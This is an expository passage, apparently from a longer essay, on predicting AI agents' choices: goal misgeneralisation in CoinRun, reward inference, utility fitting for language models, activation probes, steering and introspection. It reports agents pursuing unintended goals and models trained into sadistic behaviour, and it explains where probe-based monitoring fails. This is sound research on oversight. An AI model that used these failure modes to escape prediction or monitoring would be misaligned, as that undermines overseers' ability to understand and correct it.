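Reward functions can also agree in training and differ afterwards. The agent would have received a reward for reaching the right-hand end at exactly the same moments as it received the reward for reaching the coin. An observer who knew every step and reward in training could not tell which of the two reward functions the agent's later behaviour would fit.

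Some tests don't separate the policies either. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always goes right will collect a coin in cell 4 on its way to the wall.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of this problem uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each level resembles a long corridor with obstacles. The character starts at the far left and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on many different ones.

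Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels that each had a coin at the right-hand end. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for something other than the reward it was trained on.

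"Run right" and "run to the end wall" both fit this behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. The network's *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. A forecaster who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

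Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a crude program that chose at random between three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

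More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

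Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy. Their agent explored 50 levels of the new kind without rewards and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The researchers were testing their own company's proprietary algorithm, so this result needs independent confirmation.

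In other games, the forecaster would also have had to guess which feature of the training situation the network's policy depended on. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, although a policy of seeking lines fits the training record just as well. They trained another agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards for opening chests and each chest used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

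All these agents were networks trained on a single game. Language models have far broader training, and engineers can give them a goal in words. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to navigate mazes drawn in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. The model therefore did not show the CoinRun agent's dependence on direction.

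The model did tend to pick up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in nearly 99 per cent of these attempts, so its success rate alone would not have revealed the tendency. The behaviour resembles that of the agent with too many keys, but we don't know whether it has the same cause. It may instead come from training text that included many stories and game guides in which keys are worth picking up. The model is also fairly small, and larger ones may not behave this way.

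### Copying behaviour or inferring a reward

A forecaster can use a record of an agent's behaviour in two ways. One is to *imitate* the agent by fitting a flat mapping from observations to actions and applying it in the new situation. The other is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the forecaster infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, then calculates which actions would earn the most reward in the new situation. This produces a latent-preference model, with the inferred reward function serving as the utility function.

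Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They call the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

Suppose the engineers swap the controls in the corridor, so that the button that used to move the agent left now moves it right. A forecaster who copies the old behaviour predicts that the agent will press the same button and go the wrong way. A forecaster who has inferred a reward for reaching the coin can work out that the agent needs the other button. The reward is also shorter to state, since "1 for reaching the coin" covers corridors of any length and any position of the coin, while a table of actions needs an entry for each case.

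However, Ng and Russell's claim is about how best to define a task, while forecasters want to know what a particular agent will do. An engineer who wants a robot to drive in a new city can give it the reward inferred from human drivers and let it make a new plan. A forecaster can use that reward only if the agent would also make a new plan. A network trained on the old controls may keep pressing the old button, just as the model-free rat kept pressing a lever for food that had become disgusting. In that case, copying the network's past behaviour would give a better forecast than inferring its reward.

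The forecaster also needs to infer the right reward. Someone who watched the CoinRun agent in training would naturally have inferred that it was seeking coins, since its designers rewarded that, and would have made the wrong forecast. Noting only that it ran to the right would have led to the correct forecast, as would inferring a reward for going right. This is a single case, but it shows that inferring a reward isn't automatically the safer method.

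There is little evidence on which method predicts better in new situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that most earlier work aimed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments researchers had observed, not to generalise to new tasks. In a more recent test, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inferred values from GPT-OSS-20B's moves in a maze with a key and a door. It gave each state of the maze a value, then used McFadden's logit formula to calculate the probabilities of the four moves from the values of the states they lead to.

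The fitted model predicted 45.2 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. It described each state by the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, recorded at the end of its written reasoning. With activations from before the reasoning, the fitted model predicted only 29.2 per cent, little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. As a check, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to an ideal planner's moves and recovered much more structure, so the method works better for an agent that does take the best route. They didn't compare the method with copying, and their model looked only one step ahead, so a fuller version might do better.

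### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell's paper describes all the reward functions for which a given policy would be optimal, and there are always many of them. For example, every policy is optimal if every outcome has a reward of zero, and doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Doubling every reward is an example of *representational* ambiguity, which doesn't affect predictions because the best actions stay the same. *Experimental* ambiguity does affect them, because the best actions are the same under two reward functions in every environment the observer has seen, but differ in some other environment. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate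 experimental ambiguity, in some settings with only a few of them.

In the corridor, suppose reaching the coin is worth c to the agent and reaching the right-hand end is worth r. The first reward ends the game, and each step taken to reach it multiplies its value by 0.9. The observer puts the coin in cell 1 and the agent in cell 4, three steps from the coin and one from the right-hand end. The agent should go left only if 0.9³ × c is greater than 0.9 × r, so the coin must be worth at least 1.23 times as much as the end. If it does go left, the observer can predict that it will also go left from cells 2 and 3, where the coin is nearer, which he could not have predicted from any amount of training with the coin in cell 5.

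This inference assumes that the agent acts optimally. Arghal and colleagues list the assumptions behind Amin and Singh's method, including that the agent sees its whole environment, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

If the agent may be irrational, the ambiguity is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. The observer knows only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. An agent that always goes right could fit any of these descriptions:

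- It receives a reward for going right and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It receives a penalty for going right and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- It has no rewards at all, and its planner produces "go right" regardless.

Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. On this measure, strange descriptions like these are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. Even a sensible description of someone's wants and biases is about as simple as the version with both the planner and the reward reversed. They also argue, less formally, that a realistic account of human biases would be more complicated than these strange descriptions. Their proofs depend on choosing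 a reasonable programming language, since any description could be short in an odd enough language.

This result is a more serious problem for helping an agent than for predicting it. A person who pursues what she wants will act the same in every situation as a person who has the opposite wants and pursues the opposite of them. A forecaster can use either description, but a robot trying to please her would do terrible harm if it used the wrong one.

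Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy in its environment, which leaves nothing to predict there. A forecaster who has seen only part of the policy, or who faces a new environment, needs to know how the agent plans. If the controls are swapped, an agent whose planner always produces "go right" will press the same button as before, while an agent that plans its route to the right will press a different one. The observer has to assume something about the agent's rationality, such as that people usually choose what they want and make small random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that the observer can't get them from observation alone. The problem resembles inferring beliefs and utilities together from choices.

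### Forecasts when conditions change

Even a perfectly rational agent with a known goal can be hard to predict. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and chose the best decision according to that model. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their consequences and how well each one scored, which is much more information than a record of choices alone.

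In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Their figures for the training environment come to this:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | 1 in 2 | All |
| Other patients | 60% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

The system then has to treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. B cured everyone whose blood pressure was good, but the system may not choose it here, because whatever gave those earlier patients good blood pressure may also have made B work for them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond once a drug has changed their blood pressure.

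The observer can still work out some limits. The patients who already had good blood pressure should respond as before, so B will cure at least 40 per cent of all patients and A at least 20 per cent. According to the system's internal model, either treatment might cure none of the remaining 60 per cent or all of them. The system could therefore expect B to cure between 40 and 100 per cent of patients, and A between 20 and 80 per cent. Since these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

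Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. They prove exactly when such predictions are possible for changes that fix a variable at a known value. Whether they are possible depends on how common the new condition was in training. If 80 per cent of patients in training had had good blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the system's estimated cure rate would be at least 80 per cent for B and at most 60 per cent for A. The figure for A includes half of the patients with good blood pressure and all of the others. The observer could then safely predict B.

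Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the limits further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will change, not what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much they have seen.

The limits also widen if the agent pursues something that merely resembles the goal it was trained on. Suppose the system uses its own measure of health, which classes a patient as healthy in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the official measure does. In the original example, B might have been as much as 40 percentage points worse than A by the system's own estimate. With the imperfect measure, Bellot and colleagues' bound rises to 64 points. An observer who knows nothing about how the two measures are related can't rule anything out. The CoinRun agent illustrates the risk, because reaching the right-hand end matched the intended goal perfectly in training.

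### What a competent agent must have learned

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has a model of its environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have one. Researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from each state to each possible next state.

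The proof concerns agents that accept different goals, such as "reach this room, then that one". It shows how to recover the probabilities of an action's outcomes by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways and watching which it attempts. Suppose a lever opens a door on 30 per cent of pulls. An observer who doesn't know this asks the agent to pull it ten times and bet, by its first move, on whether the door will open at most twice or at least three times. A competent agent bets on at least three, which has a probability of 62 per cent. If the choice is between at most three and at least four, it bets on at most three, which has a probability of 65 per cent. From these two bets, the observer can infer that each pull has a roughly 26 to 35 per cent chance of opening the door. The method is much like finding out how likely someone thinks rain is by asking them to choose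 between a bet on rain and lottery tickets with known odds.

Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times that of an ideal agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an ideal agent (δ = 0) and an outcome with probability one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle 51 steps and 0.05 if it can handle 201. So the further ahead an agent can pursue its goals, the more accurate a model its choices must contain. Richens and colleagues prove that this doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, because such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

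The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't, and to less general agents.

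A behaviourist can accept all of this, because the observer recovers the model from what the agent does when given various goals. The theorem applies whatever the agent's internal design, so it would cover a version of Block's machine that looked up the right action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

The theorem also does not identify an agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model of the environment, whereas Richens and colleagues infer the model from a policy and a known goal. An observer could not have used their method to tell whether the CoinRun agent was seeking the coin or the right-hand end.

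An agent may also be able to reach every goal in its present environment without knowing how that environment would respond to a change. If two things always vary together, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. Once an intervention directly changes one of them, as the second drug changed blood pressure, the agent's choice may depend on which one it believes is the cause.

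## Predicting a language model's choices from its activations

The method of Richens and colleagues works only if the observer knows the agent's goal. A forecaster studying a language model usually doesn't know its goal, but he can offer the model thousands of choices and look for a ranking in its answers. If he has a copy of the network, he can also record its activations exactly while it reads each question, which no brain scanner can do for a person. How much the activations help depends partly on how well he could predict new choices from the answers alone.

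### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot", and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes, so for each pair they had the percentage of times a model chose each outcome instead of a single answer.

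They then looked for utilities that would account for the percentages. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. McFadden's logit model works in much the same way but assumes a different kind of random variation.

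Suppose a model picks a bicycle over a parrot 76 per cent of the time, and the parrot over a cactus 76 per cent of the time. If each variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1. Φ(0.7) is about 0.76, so the means in each pair must be about 0.7 apart, and we can set them at 0 for the cactus, 0.7 for the parrot and 1.4 for the bicycle. Since Φ(1.4) is about 0.92, the model should pick the bicycle over the cactus 92 per cent of the time, even if it has never been offered that choice. If it usually picked the cactus over the bicycle, no three means could fit all its answers. With 500 outcomes, a computer adjusts all the means and variances together until they fit the answers as well as possible.

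A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them and predicted others from the fitted utilities. The predictions were better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes such as policies and numbers of lives saved in different countries. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the comparisons left out of the fitting.

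### How far the ranking reaches

These predictions are accurate for other questions of the same kind, but critics doubt that the ranking holds when the questions change. Mazeika and colleagues had tested this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors and relabelling the options, and GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed. But the model still had to pick one of the two outcomes in every version.

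Mazeika and colleagues calculated from such forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They scored the answers differently from Mazeika and colleagues, so this was not an exact replication, but the result makes the ten-to-one figure a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do if it could treat the countries equally.

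Other models also often decline to choose when they can. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time when questions about their preferences allowed those answers. Khan and colleagues also found that models rated job applicants' cover letters differently when they had to explain their reasoning first. A forecaster therefore needs to know the format of the next question as well as its subject.

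The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. GPT-4o answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and "A" again when Mazeika and colleagues swapped them. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to choose. This is plausible for GPT-4o because its answers changed with the amount of money, but much less plausible for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that always chose the first option in the experiments reported in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026).

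When GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders, averaging over them gives an even split between the money and the car. This makes sense for measuring what GPT-4o prefers, but it discards information that could help predict its choices. The fitted utilities give each option a 50 per cent chance, whereas the simple rule that GPT-4o answers "A" predicts its choice correctly in both orders. Another simple rule, based on price alone, predicted all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices when researchers told it to act as a student who makes the most budget-friendly choice.

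Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities predict anything besides answers to such questions. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges then compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

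The judges preferred the version written after a direct appeal for effort 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have produced better work. A forecaster who expected them to work harder for outcomes they ranked higher would have been wrong. Accurate predictions of one kind of choice therefore don't guarantee accurate predictions of another kind of behaviour. The rankings may still be meaningful, since the sponsor was fictional and a conscientious person might also translate equally well for any cause.

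### Training a probe on the choices

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to predict a model's choices from its activations. The researchers studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, whose activations they could record because anyone can download both models. They gave the models two tasks at a time and let them choose which one to complete, rather than asking about states of the world. Offering real tasks avoids some of the doubts about hypothetical questions, because the model then does the task it picks.

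The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real requests from ChatGPT users, everyday instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that bring two values into conflict. The researchers used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit a utility to each task from the models' choices, and they varied the order of the tasks.

They then showed a model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. A *probe* is a simple model trained to read a quantity off such activations. This one was linear, which means that it multiplied each activation by a fixed weight and added up the results:

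predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

If there were only two activations, 3 and −1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and b were 0.1, the predicted utility would be 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.4. In Gemma, the sum includes 5,376 activations. The researchers used 4,000 tasks to find weights that made the predictions match the fitted utilities, and another 1,000 to choose a setting that keeps the probe from fitting quirks of the first 4,000 too closely. They tested the probe on the last 1,000, using utilities measured in a separate run.

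They also tested the probe on topics it had not been trained on. They sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as coding and fiction, trained the probe on 13, and predicted utilities for the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The figures below are correlations between predicted and fitted utilities, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Model | New tasks on familiar topics | Tasks on a topic left out of training |
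|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These correlations are strong, especially for topics absent from the probe's training data. Unlike a list of previously measured utilities, the probe can estimate the utility of a new task, as long as activations still relate to utilities in the same way.

### Could the text of the task be enough?

The probe might predict well without detecting anything like a preference. Activations carry much information about what a model is reading, including whether a task is a mathematics problem or a harmful request. If a model usually chooses stories over harmful requests, a probe could predict many of its choices just by distinguishing the two kinds of task.

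To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second linear probe to predict the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a *text encoder*. This is a separate network that represents what a text is about as a list of numbers. It has no access to the activations of the model that made the choices. If only the task's content mattered, and both networks represented it equally well, the two probes should have predicted equally well.

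The probes on the models' own activations did better, and their lead was larger on topics left out of training. So the activations held useful information that the encoder's output did not, but that information may not be about preference. The encoder is much smaller than Gemma or Qwen and may have captured less information about the tasks. A stricter test would use the activations of another model of the same size with different preferences. Gilg and colleagues instead kept the task the same and changed what the model was likely to choose.

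### The same tasks in a new context

The researchers first added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. Gemma and Qwen then became more or less likely to choose tasks involving cheese. The old utilities could not have predicted this change, because the researchers had measured them without the instruction. The probe's scores for the same tasks also changed. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

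In this case, the forecaster didn't need the probe, because anyone who reads "you adore cheese" can guess that the model will favour a recipe for cheese soufflé. The choice is harder to guess when the prompt says that the model loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, and the task is a mathematics problem about cheese. In experiments with conflicts like this, the correlation between the two changes was still 0.88. The instructions don't specify how the model should weigh cheese against mathematics, so the probe was probably detecting something about how the model weighed them.

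The probe was also sensitive to small changes in a character's biography. The researchers gave each model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, for example from finding talks about AI fascinating to finding them dull. They then compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task that matched the changed sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

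The hardest test used *personas*, characters that a language model plays when a prompt describes them. By default, both models play a helpful assistant, and the researchers had trained the probe only on the assistant's choices. They then prompted Gemma to play six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker, and a man who enjoys cruelty. They measured each character's utilities and checked how well the same probe predicted them.

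For all six characters, the probe did better than assuming the character had the same utilities as the assistant. The cruel character's utilities had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.146), but the probe's predictions had a positive correlation with the character's utilities (+0.243), so the probe was not just reproducing the assistant's choices.

But 0.243 is a modest correlation. Its square is about 0.06, so the predictions account for only 6 per cent of the variation in the character's utilities. If utilities and predictions both follow bell curves, we can also work out how often each forecast would put two randomly chosen tasks in the right order:

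| Forecast of the cruel character's utilities | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the assistant's | −0.146 | 45% |
| Opposite of the assistant's | +0.146 | 55% |
| Assistant's probe, read while Gemma plays the character | +0.243 | 58% |

On the same assumption, the probe would order 83 per cent of pairs correctly for the assistant. For the cruel character, the probe was only slightly better than assuming the character wants the opposite of what the assistant wants.

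The probe also remained biased towards the persona it was trained on. The researchers trained a probe on each persona's choices and tested it on the other personas. On average, its predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona being played, but 0.67 with those of the persona used in training. A forecast for a new persona would therefore partly reflect the preferences of the training persona.

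As with the lotteries and the coins in CoinRun, a record from more varied situations gave better predictions in a new one. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation for a new persona rose from 0.49 when the tasks came from one persona to 0.71 when they came from four.

The method failed when the researchers changed Qwen's weights as well as its prompt, by training it further until it behaved sadistically. The old probe's predictions then had a correlation of −0.10 with the new utilities. A probe trained on the sadistic version reached a correlation of 0.71 for that version but only 0.05 for the original. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe did carry over to characters created by further training, though the researchers chose the best layer of the network for each character after seeing the results. An old probe may therefore be unreliable on a model that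 its developers have since retrained.

### Changing the activations to change the choice

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the activity that the probe measures affects Gemma's choices. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted utility. The researchers showed Gemma two tasks and moved its activations in this direction while it read one task and in the opposite direction while it read the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the task with the raised utility about 99 per cent of the time. When they swapped the two directions, it chose the same task about 1 per cent of the time. Changes of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

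This supports a mentalist reading of Gemma's choices, because it suggests that an internal state that tracks how much the model favours a task can also affect which task it picks. But this state may be only one of several that matter, since removing the direction hardly changed Gemma's choices. The intervention that shifted Gemma's choices by 94 percentage points shifted Qwen's by only about 6, although the Qwen figure is rough because that test used only ten pairs of tasks.

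Yet the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. A measurement can help to predict something without causing it, as a barometer helps to predict rain although moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The causal test matters more for judging how far to trust the probe in a new context. If the measured state helps to produce choices, the probe's output should also change when a new context alters choices by altering that state. But if the state was only correlated with choices in the training data, the correlation might not hold in a new context.

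An internal quantity can also look like a measure of preference but be little help in predicting choices. In *The Value Axis* (2026), Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey found a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that tracks how confident the model is that its current approach to a task will succeed. They then trained copies of the model to pick a favourite word from a list. Activation along the direction rose on the favourite word in the model's answer but not in the list it was choosing from, and raising the activation on a word in the list did not make the model more likely to pick it.

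### What the probe adds to the choices

Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe's weights to choices, so a behaviourist could give the same reply she gave to brain scans and ratings. As with those measures, though, the probe predicted different choices from the ones used to fit it. The researchers trained it on an assistant that had received no instruction about cheese, and used it on one that had.

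A list of utilities records how the model chose under the old conditions, and it stays the same until someone measures the choices again. The activations add information about the new context because they depend on everything in the prompt. They reflect the new instruction before the model has made any choices under it. The snack ratings had the same advantage over a record of presses.

It also limits the probe, because the forecaster must give the model the new context before he can take a reading. To predict how the model will behave after a conversation that has not happened yet, he has to write a version of that conversation, and the forecast will be only as good as his guess about what people will say.

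Once he has written it, he could also let the model choose and observe the result. Unlike with the woman in the canteen, he can repeat this from the same starting point. For a single choice between two harmless tasks, this is simpler and more reliable than using a probe. The probe saves effort when there are many options, because 1,000 tasks need only 1,000 readings but form 499,500 pairs to compare, although a fitted ranking would not need every pair. It could also be useful when the consequences of a choice are hard to undo, because he can take the reading before the model acts.

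A forecaster without access to the activations could still feed the new instruction and the tasks to a text encoder. Gilg and colleagues compared this method with the probe on 500 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks, with a response already written for each. When Gemma played the assistant, both methods scored the harmless tasks higher. When it played the cruel character, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher, while the encoder method still scored the harmless ones higher. This is evidence that the activations reflected the change of character in a way that the encoder's output did not. However, the probe's scores did not reverse in Qwen, or in Gemma when the researchers took the reading before the response. The encoder is also a weak substitute for a person or a capable language model reading the description of a man who enjoys cruelty and guessing what he would choose.

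### Can a model predict its own choices?

A forecaster could also ask the model what it would choose. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's answer draws on information that an outside observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of what it had done. The first model predicted itself better, so it may have access to information about itself that is not in the records. The researchers interpreted this advantage as introspection.

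*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this kind of comparison because the two models may have learned from different data or may generalise in different ways. One could therefore be better at predicting its own outputs without introspecting. Suppose the first model predicts 70 per cent of its own choices and the second predicts 60 per cent of them. If a third model that is almost a copy of the first also predicts 70 per cent, the first model's advantage comes from the kind of model it is rather than from introspection. A stricter test therefore compares the first model with one as similar to it as possible.

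The objection matters more to someone who wants to know whether language models introspect than to a forecaster. If a model predicts its own choices better than any available outsider does, a forecaster should use its predictions, whatever the reason for their accuracy. But that reason affects whether the predictions will stay accurate in a new situation. A model that has learned general facts about its past behaviour may keep repeating them after a new instruction has changed what it would do, whereas a model whose answer depends on its current state might adjust its prediction.

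Later results are mixed. The 2025 paper describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure computer code, and found that the models could then describe this behaviour (for example, "The code I write is insecure"). Such descriptions of a general tendency are useful to a forecaster, but they don't show that a model could predict which of two tasks it would pick. The paper itself reports that models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language, though a model that can't report accurately on its grammar might still be able to report which tasks it favours. The paper also notes that Binder and colleagues' models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection, so models without that training may lack the ability.

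Some of the more recent studies listed in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) test something different, such as whether a model can recognise noise that researchers have added to its activations. A model could pass that test and still be bad at predicting its own choices. A more useful experiment for a forecaster would give a model a new instruction, ask it which tasks it will now choose, and compare its answers with a probe's predictions for the same tasks. Gilg and colleagues' cheese and mathematics problems would suit this well, because the instruction alone does not determine the model's choice.

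## When internal information does not govern action

A probe can predict a model's choices from information the model does not use to make them. A network computes its activations from the prompt, so they can contain information about almost anything in the prompt. Later layers may use this information, counteract it or leave it unused. Gilg and colleagues' interventions suggest that Gemma uses the information their preference probe read, but the interventions had little effect on Qwen.

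### Checking what a probe has found

A probe with enough adjustable weights can succeed by memorising which words go with which labels, even if the labels mean nothing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks in which researchers test for this by giving each word a random label. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is little evidence that the network represents anything. A forecaster should also compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the text of the prompt, and test both on kinds of prompt that neither was trained on.

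These comparisons can show that the activations contain the information, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it. They can remove the direction the probe found, add more of it (*steering*), or replace some activations with those from another prompt (*patching*). *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed certain decodable features without affecting behaviour.

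*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a direction in a small language model's activations that distinguished names already in the prompt from names that were not. Removing this direction worsened the model's bad predictions at one stage of training, when it should have improved them if the direction had caused them. Removing random directions made almost no difference, so the damage was not a general effect of interfering with the activations.

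In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) applied several of these checks to risky choices. People who are losing at a casino tend to take more risks while the loss is still open, and fewer once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett gave Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scenarios with open or settled gains and losses, and asked it to bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished settled from open outcomes, even in new prompts written by a different language model.

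At first this direction also seemed to predict the bets, which were 84 francs larger when the reading was one standard deviation higher. But once Walsh and Barkett accounted for other features of the prompts, such as the topic and the size of the gain or loss, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was indistinguishable from zero. Steering towards "settled" raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, depending on its strength, and steering towards "open" also raised it, by 12. If the direction controlled betting, one of these should have raised the average bet and the other lowered it.

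This doesn't show that Gemma's choices are unaffected by whether a loss is settled. Steering also had little effect when the researchers asked whether an outcome was settled. The share of "settled" answers rose from 14 to 20 per cent with steering one way and fell to 12 per cent with steering the other way. The steered direction may therefore be a by-product of whatever process in Gemma distinguishes settled from unsettled outcomes.

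### An answer printed in the prompt

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) wanted to know whether a language model represents the route it rejects. Each prompt described a set of routes that began with a choice between A and B and ended in rewards. Sion planned to record the model's activations just before it answered and train a probe to predict from them where the rejected route would have ended.

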